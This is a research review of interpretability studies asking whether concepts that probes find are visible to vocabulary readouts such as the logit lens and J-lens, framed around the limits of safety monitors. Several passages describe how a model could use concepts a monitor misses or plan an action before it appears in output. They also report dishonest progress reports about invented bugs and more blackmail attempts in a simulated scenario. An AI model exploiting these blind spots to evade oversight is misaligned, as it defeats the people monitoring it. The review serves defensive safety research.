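Garcia gave Qwen3-8B passages that mention 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 cats and asked how many cats there were. The 4,320 prompts also varied the number of similar animals, the length of the passage and the spacing of the cats. For each layer, Garcia averaged the activations over every position where a cat appears and trained a regression probe to predict the count from that average. The probe's R², the share of the variation in the true counts that its predictions account for, was 0.977 at layer 0, peaked at 0.997 and was 0.992 at layer 35, the last. When the logit lens was applied to the same averages, its accuracy at picking the right number from the number tokens peaked at 23.4%, at layer 21.

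R² and accuracy are hard to compare, but a second test put the probe and the model on the same scale. Garcia used passages with one to nine cats and took activations only from the last prompt position, where the model produces its answer. Among the nine digits, the model gave the highest score to the right one 13.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Rounding an early-layer probe's estimate to the nearest digit gave the right answer 98.7% of the time. The gap was smaller on three similar tasks:

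| Task | Model's top digit | Probe's estimate, rounded | Top digit after retraining nine rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting animals | 13.7% | 98.7% | 60.7% |
| Counting letters | 49.3% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Length of a list | 57.7% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Single-digit addition | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

Garcia's explanation is that the model stores the count in a direction that does not affect the digits' scores. The cosine between the probe's direction and the unembedding rows for numbers averaged 0.016 in absolute value and did not exceed 0.032 at any layer. By comparison, a probe for the token that the model was about to produce had a cosine of 0.115.

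To test the idea, Garcia retrained only the nine rows of the unembedding that belong to the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 of the unembedding's roughly 622 million weights. This repaired much of the model's ability to choose between digits, as the table's last column shows. But when the model wrote freely, its accuracy at counting animals fell from 7.2% to 0%.

Garcia attributes this failure to the model's habit of opening with phrases such as "Let's see, I need to count", but that cannot be the whole reason. In one test, the unmodified model almost always wrote a digit within eight tokens, and the modified one never did. The new rows therefore seem to have made digits less likely in ordinary text. When Garcia forced the modified model to write a digit, accuracy returned to 59.2%. Training small additions to the attention layers instead changes what reaches the last position, and this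 gave 83.1% accuracy in free text.

### Problems with the counting evidence

The cosine of 0.016 between the count direction and the number rows is close to what random directions would give. In a space with d dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.012 for the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B. Garcia measured 0.013 for random directions. The cosine therefore shows that the count direction has no special relationship with the number rows, but not that anything keeps the two apart. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem with an earlier claim that the vectors for unrelated concepts lie at right angles. Other researchers pointed out that random vectors nearly do so too.

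The cosine also doesn't measure how large the activation is along the concept's direction, so a concept with a small cosine can still affect the output if its coordinate is large. In the three-coordinate example, the cosine between the "yes" row and the third coordinate's axis is 0.01, and the concept has little effect on the output because that coordinate is only 5 or −5. If it were 500, it would add 5 to the logit of "yes", ignoring normalization.

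The result also depends on the method used to find the direction. The weights of a regression probe give the best direction for reading the count, which may not be the direction in which activations move as the count grows. When Garcia estimated a direction from differences between average activations in the last five layers, the cosine was 0.038. This is about three times the random value, though Garcia describes it as near random.

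In Qwen3-14B the cosine was 0.006, about half of what chance predicts, and Garcia concludes that the problem grows with model size. But the digit rows are similar to one another (their average cosine is 0.735 in the 8B model), so the nine cosines are closer to one measurement than to nine. A random direction would often have a cosine this low.

The cosine does not predict when the model fails. Garcia also wrote more natural passages about birds, tools, books and other things, and gave them to Qwen3-8B in its chat format. The cosine was 0.015, yet the model answered correctly 88.7% of the time. Later layers and written reasoning can evidently carry a count to the output even when its direction is not aligned with the digits. On the original kind of prompt, also in chat format, only 22% of the model's first tokens were the right digit, because it usually began with a marker that opens its reasoning.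 It still reached the right answer 91% of the time.

The averaged activations raise a different worry, because no single state in the model contains them. To compute the average, someone must first find every cat in the passage, which is much of the task. The high score at layer 0 also suggests that the probe needs little from the model. The true counts vary so widely that R² overstates the probe's accuracy. By a rough calculation, an R² of 0.977 leaves a typical error of about 0.6 cats, and 0.997 leaves about 0.2. On easy prompts, layer 0 reached only 0.664. So the first layer holds a rough count, perhaps because an attention head that picks out the word "cat" passes on a stronger signal when the word appears more often.

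The logit lens also had a disadvantage because Qwen3 encodes 12 as two tokens, which left about one prompt in six without a single-token answer.

The measurements at the last prompt position avoid the problem of averaging because they use a single state that the model computes. R² there was at least 0.99 from layer 2 onwards. This is the best evidence in the study, and it shows that the count is present outside the middle layers as well. A linear classifier trained on last-layer activations chose the right digit every time, while the unembedding chose it only 10% of the time. The last layer therefore still held the count, but the output scores for the digits did not reflect it.

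That classifier also casts doubt on Garcia's account of why the nine new rows reached only 60.7%. Garcia attributes this mainly to competition from the other 150,000 or so tokens, but the test that produced this figure compared only the nine digits, which makes the new rows a nine-way linear classifier on the last-layer activation. Garcia's second explanation fits better. About 84% of the variation in last-layer activations was between prompts with the same count, so the few hundred training examples may have been too few. On an earlier set of prompts, nine retrained rows reached 93.8%.

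### False claims about a video

Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, studied a failure closer to what a safety monitor might look for. They tested eight open models that take video, sound and text together, using 500 film clips with four questions each, two about what the viewer sees and two about what the viewer hears. In each pair, one question describes the scene correctly and the other gets one detail wrong, for example by calling a maroon shirt blue, while asking about something else. The model can choose one of four ordinary answers or one of two options that reject the question, one for a wrong visual detail and one for a wrong audio detail.

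Seven of the eight models correctly answered 54% to 75% of the questions that contained no false claims, but they rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual claims and 6.6% of the false audio claims. The eighth, Qwen3-Omni, rejected 72.8% of the false visual claims, but it also rejected many questions that contained no false claims.

The researchers then trained probes on the last prompt position to tell false claims from correct questions, and used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct option's letter. Three models stood out because the lens showed almost nothing at any layer:

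| Model | Probe accuracy, visual claims | Highest lens probability, false claims | Highest lens probability, correct questions | Correct questions answered properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 84.4% | 0.001 | 0.007 | 71–75% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 83.2% | 0.000 | 0.040 | 54–57% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 99.3% | 0.001 | 0.004 | 66–67% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that in these models the unembedding is misaligned with the signal that the probe finds. The last two columns of the table undermine that conclusion, because the lens also showed almost nothing on the correct questions, most of which the models answered correctly. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own output, so the correct letter should have had a high probability there. Either the figures leave out the last layer, or the lens tracked the wrong form of the letter, such as one with a space in front of it. If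 the last layer is missing, the figures show only that a letter becomes probable very late in these models, whatever the question. Either way, the figures show nothing specific to false claims.

The comparison is also uneven because the probe tested for the concept of a false claim, while the lens tested for the letter that the prompt assigned to rejection. A fairer test would check whether words such as "wrong" or "mismatch" rise in the lens readout.

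The probe results should also be discounted, because the wording of the questions gives away some of the answers. A classifier given only the question's text reached 73.4% accuracy on visual claims and 71.4% on audio claims. Nguyen and colleagues removed from the activations what they could predict from that text, then trained new probes. For all models except Baichuan-Omni-1.5, the new probes reached 77% to 81% on visual claims and 65% to 70% on audio claims. The visual probes still beat the text classifier by a few points, but the audio probes did not.

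Baichuan-Omni-1.5's 99% probe accuracy looks like an artefact, because the probe reached it at layer 2 and it persisted when the text was removed. The researchers suggest that it reflects the raw output of the parts that process video and sound, but both questions in a pair use the same clip, so that output cannot explain how the probe told them apart. Excluding this result leaves two models, with probe accuracies of 83% to 84% before the discount and about 79% after it.

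The output scores also contained a trace of the concept. In the seven models that rarely rejected a question, the right rejection ranked second among the six options on 23.0% of the false claims, but on only 15.2% of the matching correct questions. A monitor that compared all the scores would therefore get a weak warning that the chosen answer does not give.

### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave 12 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the base Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

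The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter and layer, and tested each probe on words not in its training data. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. At the end of the prompt, where the model answers, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80% at every layer. Attention seems to carry only part of the information from the word to the end of the prompt.

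Datta and colleagues also argue that the last layers suppress the correct count. They used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, attention in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the effect came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern.

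This measurement doesn't establish suppression. It covers about 100 prompts, all of which the model got wrong, and the variance is high. The wrong answer has to finish ahead on those prompts, so the gap would tend to widen towards the last layer even if no component suppressed the right count. The same layers could instead strengthen a default answer. In a model that nearly always answers "1", they would then favour the right answer whenever the count is 1. A comparison with correctly answered prompts would help to separate these explanations. The logit lens is also unreliable in the earlier layers, so the starting point of the gap is uncertain.

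Activation patching, in which researchers copy a component's output from one run of the model into another, provides some separate evidence. Datta and colleagues changed the word or letter in a prompt, then restored the original output of one component at a time. Restoring the output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the model away from the original prompt's correct count, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. This supports the idea that some late components move the model away from the right answer, but the effect is modest and the clearest case is a single head.

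### Why training can leave a concept unread

It may seem odd that a model trained only to predict words would hold a concept that its word scores do not reveal. The training signal shows why it can happen. Let w_t be the unembedding row for token t, p_t the probability that the model gives it, and y_t equal to 1 if t is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. Leaving out normalization, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last-layer vector h is

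∂loss/∂h = Σ_t (p_t − y_t) w_t

Training moves h against this gradient, towards the row of the token that came next and away from the rows of tokens that the model wrongly predicted. A concept therefore helps if it makes the right next tokens more likely, even if its name is not among them. A model that detects that a noun must follow has to raise the scores of thousands of nouns, but it does not need to raise the score of the word "noun". At best, a vocabulary readout would show a list of nouns, and a person would have to work out what they have in common.

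Training puts even less pressure on the middle layers to align with the output vocabulary. The gradient at a middle layer is the last-layer gradient passed back through the layers in between, so a concept can be stored in any direction that later layers can use to improve predictions.

Formal results about concept directions do not contradict this. The best-known ones, by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, help explain why language models represent concepts as directions, but they model only the last step of the computation, from the final vector to the next-token probabilities. Lee and colleagues stress that the theorems therefore cover only the last layer, although researchers often cite them to justify work on middle layers. Park and colleagues also define a concept through pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", and take its direction from the difference between their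 unembedding rows. A concept defined this way is already visible in the vocabulary, but the theorems give no reason to expect that a concept like "the user is being misled" is visible there too.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how strongly the training signal acts on concept directions. They studied two Pythia models at 19 points during training, with 12 concepts such as part of speech, type of name and word frequency. For each concept, a probe's weights defined a subspace of k dimensions within the d dimensions of the residual stream. The researchers then calculated π, the share of the loss gradient's squared length that lies in that subspace. A random subspace would contain a share of k/d on average, so they used the score

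log₂(π / (k/d))

and subtracted the same score for a control probe trained on random labels. A positive result means that the loss is more sensitive to the concept's directions than to those of the control probe.

From training step 64 onwards, the result was positive in 90% of the measurements for the larger model and 87% for the smaller one, so the directions that probes find are mostly relevant to prediction. But the sensitivity often fell after an early peak while the probes stayed accurate. Decoding and output clearly diverged for word frequency. The larger model's predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at step 128 and then moved away from them, while a probe could still decode word frequency.

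Wang and colleagues show that a concept can matter to the training loss without having to appear by name in the output. They caution that their measure does not show whether a model relies on a concept, and they did not check whether the concept directions line up with the words that name those concepts.

Garcia applies a similar argument to digits. The gradient for a token's unembedding row is (p_t − y_t)h, so the row for "3" moves towards the activations that come before a "3" in the training text. Most of these activations come from dates, numbered lists and similar text, and few from counting objects. To test this, Garcia trained the digit rows on arithmetic for 3,000 steps. Their cosine with the count direction stayed at about 0.01, and counting accuracy fell from 24.5% to 18.0%. Training the rows on counting prompts raised the cosine from 0.007 to 0.028 and accuracy to 51.5%, so what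 the digits stood for mattered more than how many of them the training text contained.

Garcia adds that a right angle, once formed, sustains itself. The formula does not support this, because the gradient depends on the prediction error and the activation, and a right angle alone does not make either one zero. If the rows don't move, the scarcity of counting text is the better explanation.

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that lower a model's confidence by making the residual stream vector longer. These neurons are therefore not evidence that models store concepts in the directions that the unembedding ignores.

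### Where probes work best

Probe accuracy often peaks in the middle of the network, though not for every concept. Lee and colleagues collect many examples. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, a probe that identifies whose piece occupies each square reached 99% accuracy at the fourth layer examined. Probes for the time and location of real-world things stop improving about halfway through the network. Political perspective, hallucination, persuasion, pessimism and refusal are clearest in the middle layers.

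The false claims in Nguyen and colleagues' study follow this pattern. In six of the models, a probe that combined visual and audio questions scored highest between layers 14 and 17, at 70% to 72%. By the last layer it had fallen to 63% to 66%, losing between a quarter and two fifths of its advantage over guessing.

Counting does not follow this pattern. Garcia's count probe worked best at the second or third layer in Qwen3-8B and Pythia-410M, but at layer 30 in Mistral-7B and layer 39 in Qwen3-14B, both close to the end of the network. Even for the same task, the best layer in one model does not reliably predict the best layer in another.

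Lee and colleagues list the mid-network peak as an open problem, because the theory predicts linear structure at the last layer while experiments find it most clearly before that. They also note that many of the known non-linear representations, such as spirals for numbers, come from the last layer. So when a linear probe performs worse near the output, the concept may still be there in a non-linear form.

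The studies can be sorted by whether a concept fades, survives without being read, or rotates into a new direction:

| Concept | New probe on the last layer, where the model answers | Most likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of animals (Garcia) | 100% | Survives, barely read |
| False claim about a video (Nguyen and colleagues) | 63–66%, down from 70–72% | Fades in part |
| Number of letters (Datta and colleagues) | Below 80% | Survives in part |

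In all three cases, a probe on the last layer would still find some information about the concept, so none is a clear example of a concept that exists only in the middle layers. For letters, much of the information seems to be lost between the word and the end of the prompt, so the loss is more across token positions than across layers.

The studies provide little evidence about rotation, because none of them reports applying a middle-layer probe unchanged to the last layer. Garcia came closest by training a map from each layer's activations to the last layer's and then applying the digit rows. This corrected lens should have found the count if the layers simply rotated it into a direction that the digit rows respond to. It was right 25% of the time, which is chance for the four counts tested, while the uncorrected lens reached 45.8% at its best layer. This is consistent with the count surviving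 to the last layer without the output layer using it.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model's own computation. One is that the input reveals the answer, as the wording of the video questions partly did. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a probe that predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. The probe was about 93% accurate, but a baseline that saw only the word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time. Control probes with random labels help detect this problem, as does testing on unseen words, which Datta and colleagues did.

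The second possibility is that the model holds the concept but does not use it to produce the output. Nguyen and colleagues raised the models' scores for the rejection options whenever their probe detected a false claim. This improved the average of the accuracies on correct and false questions by 15.0 percentage points, or by 9.9 when the loss on correct questions was limited to 3 points. The signal is therefore accurate enough for an outside tool to use, but the experiment does not show that the models use it themselves. Most of the models also gained partly by rejecting more questions of every kind.

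In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B with an approximation made of many simpler features. They then traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the score of the next token. In one example, a harassment report quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform...". The model may represent the toxicity of the quotation while predicting a harmless word such as "removed".

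For toxicity, the two sets of features were largely separate. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score cut its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing the features that contributed only to that token changed it every time but left the probe's average score at 101.8. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing output are separate computations.

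Part of that separation comes from the study's design, because the researchers put features that contributed to both scores in a third group. Removing this shared group lowered the toxicity score further, to 36.5, and changed the next token in 38% of prompts. So some of what the toxicity probe detects also affects the output.

For truthfulness, which matters more for catching deception, the separation was weaker. Removing the probe's own features lowered its score only from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of prompts, while removing the shared features lowered the score to 2.9 and changed the token in 67%. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the truthfulness probe's own features changed neither the score nor the token, so the test is uninformative for that model. Palit and colleagues also checked only the most likely next token. A concept that does not change that token could still alter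 the model's confidence or, through attention, what it writes several words later.

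## Whether the unread concepts affect what the model does

A safety monitor does not need to detect a concept that has no influence on the model's behaviour. One could therefore defend vocabulary readouts by arguing that the concepts they miss have no such influence.

### The argument from outputs

A language model acts only by producing tokens, and it chooses each token from the scores that the unembedding produces. A concept can therefore affect what the model writes, including any commands it sends to other software, only by changing those scores. This does not by itself show that reading the scores is enough to catch every important concept.

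The premises are sound, but they show only that an influential concept must change some score at some position. A monitor also has to identify which concept caused the change, and do so in time.

A concept can affect the output without being named in it. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a series of past choices between A and B and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and reply with a single character. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents between the two versions reversed the model's choice of letter in both.

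A model can also use a concept to keep that concept's name out of its output. In another test, a sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name a country that the sentence did not describe. Across 63 such prompts, removing the implied concept's J-lens vector from the earlier middle layers made the model about five times as likely to wrongly give that concept as its answer. The same removal hardly affected its ability to name the concept when asked to. Someone who saw only the answer "Japan" could not have known that the model was using the concept of France to avoid naming it.

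Even when a concept leaves a trace in the output, the trace may be too weak to act on. Suppose the concept "the user is being misled" is present in 1% of conversations and raises the probability of a particular reassuring sentence from 20% to 40%. Seeing that sentence raises the probability that the concept is present from 1% to only about 2%. Ten independent signs of the same strength would raise it to about 91%, but the monitor's designers would need to know all ten in advance, and how often each occurs in conversations where the concept is absent.

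A concept can also affect the output many tokens later. When Claude continued a poem whose first line ended in "night", the J-lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line, which came out as "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" at that point changed the ending to "morning light". If a model with access to other software had planned a harmful action this way, a monitor that waited for the word to appear in the output might have raised the alarm only after the model had taken several steps to prepare.

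The J-lens partly avoids both problems because it estimates an activation's effect on later outputs as well as the next one. A claim that experiments can test can then replace the argument from outputs. The claim is that the concepts that control a model's behaviour have a component in the J-space, the small part of an activation that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce.

### Swapping concepts inside and outside the J-space

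The best evidence for this claim comes from experiments in which Gurnee and colleagues split a concept's representation into two parts and tested each one. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model was about to say "Soccer", the researchers swapped the activation's components along the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position, and the model said "Rugby".

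That result alone doesn't show that the J-space is special, since a direction outside it might work just as well. The researchers therefore built a representation of each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this representation into two parts. The J-space part was the best nonnegative combination of 16 J-lens vectors, which accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder was everything else.

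The second experiment used two-hop questions, which are factual questions with one unstated step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the spider. Swapping the representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Here the researchers represented each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracting the average over all the intermediate concepts. The J-space part of this representation, made of 25 J-lens vectors, typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance.

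They also repeated the swaps of the remainder while clamping the J-space, that is, holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their values from an unaltered run so that later layers could not write the new concept into them.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the five likeliest words | Two-hop questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
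| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder usually works by causing later layers to put the new concept into the J-space. This is encouraging for vocabulary readouts, because a concept that starts outside the J-space may have to enter it before the model can reason with it, and a monitor that reads every middle layer could detect it there.

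Such a small part may have such a large effect because later components respond to it more strongly. The researchers fed single directions into each layer's MLP and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced up to about ten times as much output as random directions. They also found a small group of attention heads that copy J-space contents between positions with unusual accuracy.

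### How much the swaps prove

The naming experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from its figures, because J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that tend to make the model say particular words. Taking the 16 best-fitting vectors out of a concept's representation removes much of what would make the model say the concept's name, so the remainder would be unlikely to do so reliably.

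The researchers also rescaled every change in this experiment to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance is originally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling makes it almost four times stronger relative to the remainder. The comparison therefore shows each part's effect per unit of length, not how much each contributes in an ordinary run.

The fall to 0% under clamping has a similar weakness. The researchers clamped the J-lens coordinates at every layer, and in the last few layers a token's J-lens vector nearly matches its row in the unembedding. Clamping the coordinate there nearly fixes the word's score, which would block the new word regardless of how the concept reached those layers.

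The two-hop experiment largely avoids these problems because it changes one concept and measures another. Making the model more likely to say "ant" does not in itself make it more likely to say "6". The clamp also applied to the intermediate concept and not to the answer, but it covered the other tokens in the concept's J-space part too, so it blocked more than the concept's name.

A swap of "France" for "China" could still work if the vector for "France" contained some of the vector for "Paris". The researchers checked this by swapping the intermediates and the answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If it had worked only by bringing in part of the answer, the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Nanda considers this good evidence against that explanation in Claude. His replication on Qwen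 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer worked better, doesn't provide such evidence.

The two-hop results are therefore good evidence that the J-space carries intermediate steps in Claude, although swaps often fail. On a separate set of 50 questions, swapping the J-lens vectors gave the expected new answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some failures may come from errors in the J-lens vectors. In others, the model may have used a form of the concept that the J-lens does not capture.

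### Information the model uses outside the J-space

The clearest evidence that a model can use a concept absent from the J-lens comes from line wrapping. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages broken into lines of roughly equal width. To continue such a passage, Claude has to track how many characters it has written on the current line. Claude broke its lines at about the right place, yet number words and numerals almost never appeared in the J-lens.

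The same information appeared in the J-lens when the task explicitly required it. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the J-lens at 20 positions in the prompt. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F" for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at more positions. Replacing the J-lens vectors for the forties with those for the sixties changed the answers to "65" and "S" but did not move the line breaks.

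That last result adds little on its own, because a swap exchanges the amounts of two vectors in an activation and changes almost nothing if neither is present. The important finding is that the model wrapped its lines correctly while the J-lens showed no count.

A companion experiment used passages whose language was obvious but never named. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever the task, but it affected only some of the answers. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model called the passage French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

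| Task | Was the information in the J-lens? | Did swapping it change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Name an author who writes in it | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | No |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that length | Yes | Yes |
| Continue with correct line breaks | Almost never | No |

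The language experiment used eight passages, and the line-wrapping experiment used eleven. In the language experiment, the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens. The model could still attend to the unaltered passage, so the continuation may have relied on the passage's J-space contents. The experiment shows that the model did not need the label at the question to continue the passage, but it does not show that the model did so without using the J-space at all.

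An output-layer monitor would have missed the character count, which was affecting the output, but it would have detected "Spanish", a label that was not driving the continuation.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with probes on the same text. They built probes for four properties (programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalization) and removed each probe's J-space component. Text that had the property raised the probe's score by three to six standard deviations. For a sentence in the past tense, the score rose by about six, but "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. The earlier test with a passage about past events showed that Claude's next-word predictions still follow the tense in such cases, so the model relies on a concept that a probe detects and the J-lens misses.

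The reverse also happened when the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens, while the output of the probe for Python code barely changed. A J-lens readout can therefore reflect what the model has been told to think about rather than what it has recognized in the text.

The arithmetic results are mixed. In "(4+17)*2+7=", the J-lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42, and swapping either one changed the answer as expected. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to have happened outside the J-space. In simple questions about numbers, the researchers swapped one small number for another at normal strength, and none of the 48 swaps produced the expected answer, compared with 42 of 48 for countries. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents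 them in directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for the corresponding tokens. A vocabulary readout would be unreliable in either case.

Most of these examples involve low-level properties of text, which safety monitors rarely need to detect. They show that a model can use information without leaving a J-lens trace, but not that it could plan a deception that way. Gurnee and colleagues warn, however, that if training reinforced a harmful behaviour often enough, the behaviour might become as routine as line wrapping and leave as little trace.

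### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To see how much of what the model does depends on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the activation's components along the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position. They kept the components for any token among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not directly block its answer. They used three strengths of removal, which differed in how wide a range of layers they covered.

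When the J-space components were removed at the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. The model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Where they did change, the original prediction often depended on something the model had inferred about the whole passage, such as the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of the botanist who named a species. Without the components, the model still wrote fluently but gave a more generic continuation.

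Tests on 14 tasks showed the same division. Even heavy removal hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical, picking the odd one out, or finding an answer in a given text. But it lowered performance on translation, summarization, analogies, code-breaking, trivia questions and sonnet writing to well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on math problems fell less when the model wrote out its reasoning.

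The model could still do some tasks after the researchers removed J-lens vectors, but this doesn't prove that it can do them with no J-space at all. They removed ten vectors at a time, and they estimate that about 25 are typically active. Nanda points out that J-lens vectors are noisy approximations, so removing one may take away only part of the concept. Some of these tasks may need only a little J-space content, and enough may have remained.

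J-space contents can also affect longer and more consequential behaviour. The same researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted it during a task. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. When they asked for a progress report, the model's average dishonesty score was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.25 before training. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score unchanged.

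On a second set of tests, which instructed the model to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 vectors raised it only to 0.23, so about half of the improvement remained. That half may depend on J-space words outside the researchers' list, or on changes that the J-lens does not capture. Removing words related to testing, such as "fake", also made Claude more likely to attempt blackmail in a simulated scenario.

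### Function vectors

Experiments with function vectors provide evidence from other models. These vectors are steering directions that make a model carry out a task, such as responding to a country with its capital. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, ICML 2026) tested whether function vectors work even when the logit lens does not show the answer.

The study covered 12 tasks and six models, namely the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each task, Nadaf wrote eight differently worded prompt templates. The function vector for a layer ℓ was the average activation at the last token of 15 prompts that included correct worked examples, minus the average for 15 prompts without examples:

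FV_ℓ = mean(h_ℓ with examples) − mean(h_ℓ without examples)

Nadaf then added the vector, multiplied by a strength α, to new prompts. Testing each template's vector on the other seven templates gave 4,032 template pairs across all tasks and models. The vectors usually worked about as well on the new wording as on the original.

The comparison with the logit lens covers only the 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counted as successful if its average accuracy was above 10%. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the right answer's first token was among its top ten tokens in more than 10% of cases.

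| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens shows the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not show the answer | 10 | 1 |

In some of the ten cases of interest, the gap was very large. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached 88% at layer 4, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%. Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry instructions for a computation, which later layers carry out, rather than the answer. This fits the finding that steering works best in early layers while answers become readable only in late ones.

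Much of the gap probably comes from how the study scored the two methods. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the generated text, which was usually five tokens long, whereas the lens had to show the answer's first token immediately. Nadaf also applied the lens to runs without steering, in which the model may not have been about to answer.

A follow-up test applied the lens after steering, and for capitals in Llama the lens still showed the answer in at most 7.8% of cases. But the lens measurements seem to include the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's actual output. If the steered model had begun its reply with the capital, the lens would have shown it there. So the model must often have written something else first, or the test checked for the wrong form of the token. Either way, the 88% and 7.8% figures measure different things.

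Some of the ten cases are weak for other reasons. In three, the task is to give the first letter of a word, and the scoring rule would also count a model as correct if it repeated the whole word. In another, the task is to name the category something belongs to, and steering accuracy in the base Llama model averaged 8.5%, below the study's threshold.

The study did test a corrected lens, but only a limited one. It multiplied each coordinate by its own factor and added a constant:

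T_ℓ(h) = (1 + δ_ℓ) ⊙ h + b_ℓ

Here ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. This transformation can stretch or shift an activation but, unlike the full tuned lens, cannot rotate it. It brought only one of 14 cases above the threshold (the main comparison used ten cases). Nadaf did not try the J-lens.

A small neural network trained as a probe found the answer in five of the ten cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the probe ranked the right answer in its top ten 91% of the time, against 8% for the logit lens and 35% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. This supports the view that trained probes can find information that the output vocabulary does not show. Nadaf describes the information as nonlinearly encoded but did not train an ordinary linear probe, which might also have found it.

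The other five cases are less informative than they seem. Three involve the colours of objects. There are so few common colours that a control probe could get the right one into its top ten almost every time without any information about the object, so a real probe could hardly do better.

When the function vectors were projected through the unembedding, the top tokens were mostly meaningless fragments, even where steering accuracy was above 90%. On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task. An instruction to name a capital need not produce the token "Paris", so a better test would have checked for words such as "capital". Still, the fragments that Nadaf lists do not name the tasks either. A monitor using the logit lens could therefore miss an instruction in an early layer and detect only its result later.

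The conference abstract of *Steerable but Not Decodable* goes further and concludes that "vocabulary-projection tools are blind" to such interventions in the most widely used model families. The evidence is too narrow to support that conclusion. The lens succeeded in most of the 72 cases, and in Mistral the steered answers often became clearly visible, rising from 1.2% to 91.8% for object colours. Applying the J-lens to the same vectors would directly test whether the problem extends beyond the logit lens. The answer is not obvious, because Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier research in which function vectors could be interpreted in terms of the vocabulary.

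### How far the results extend

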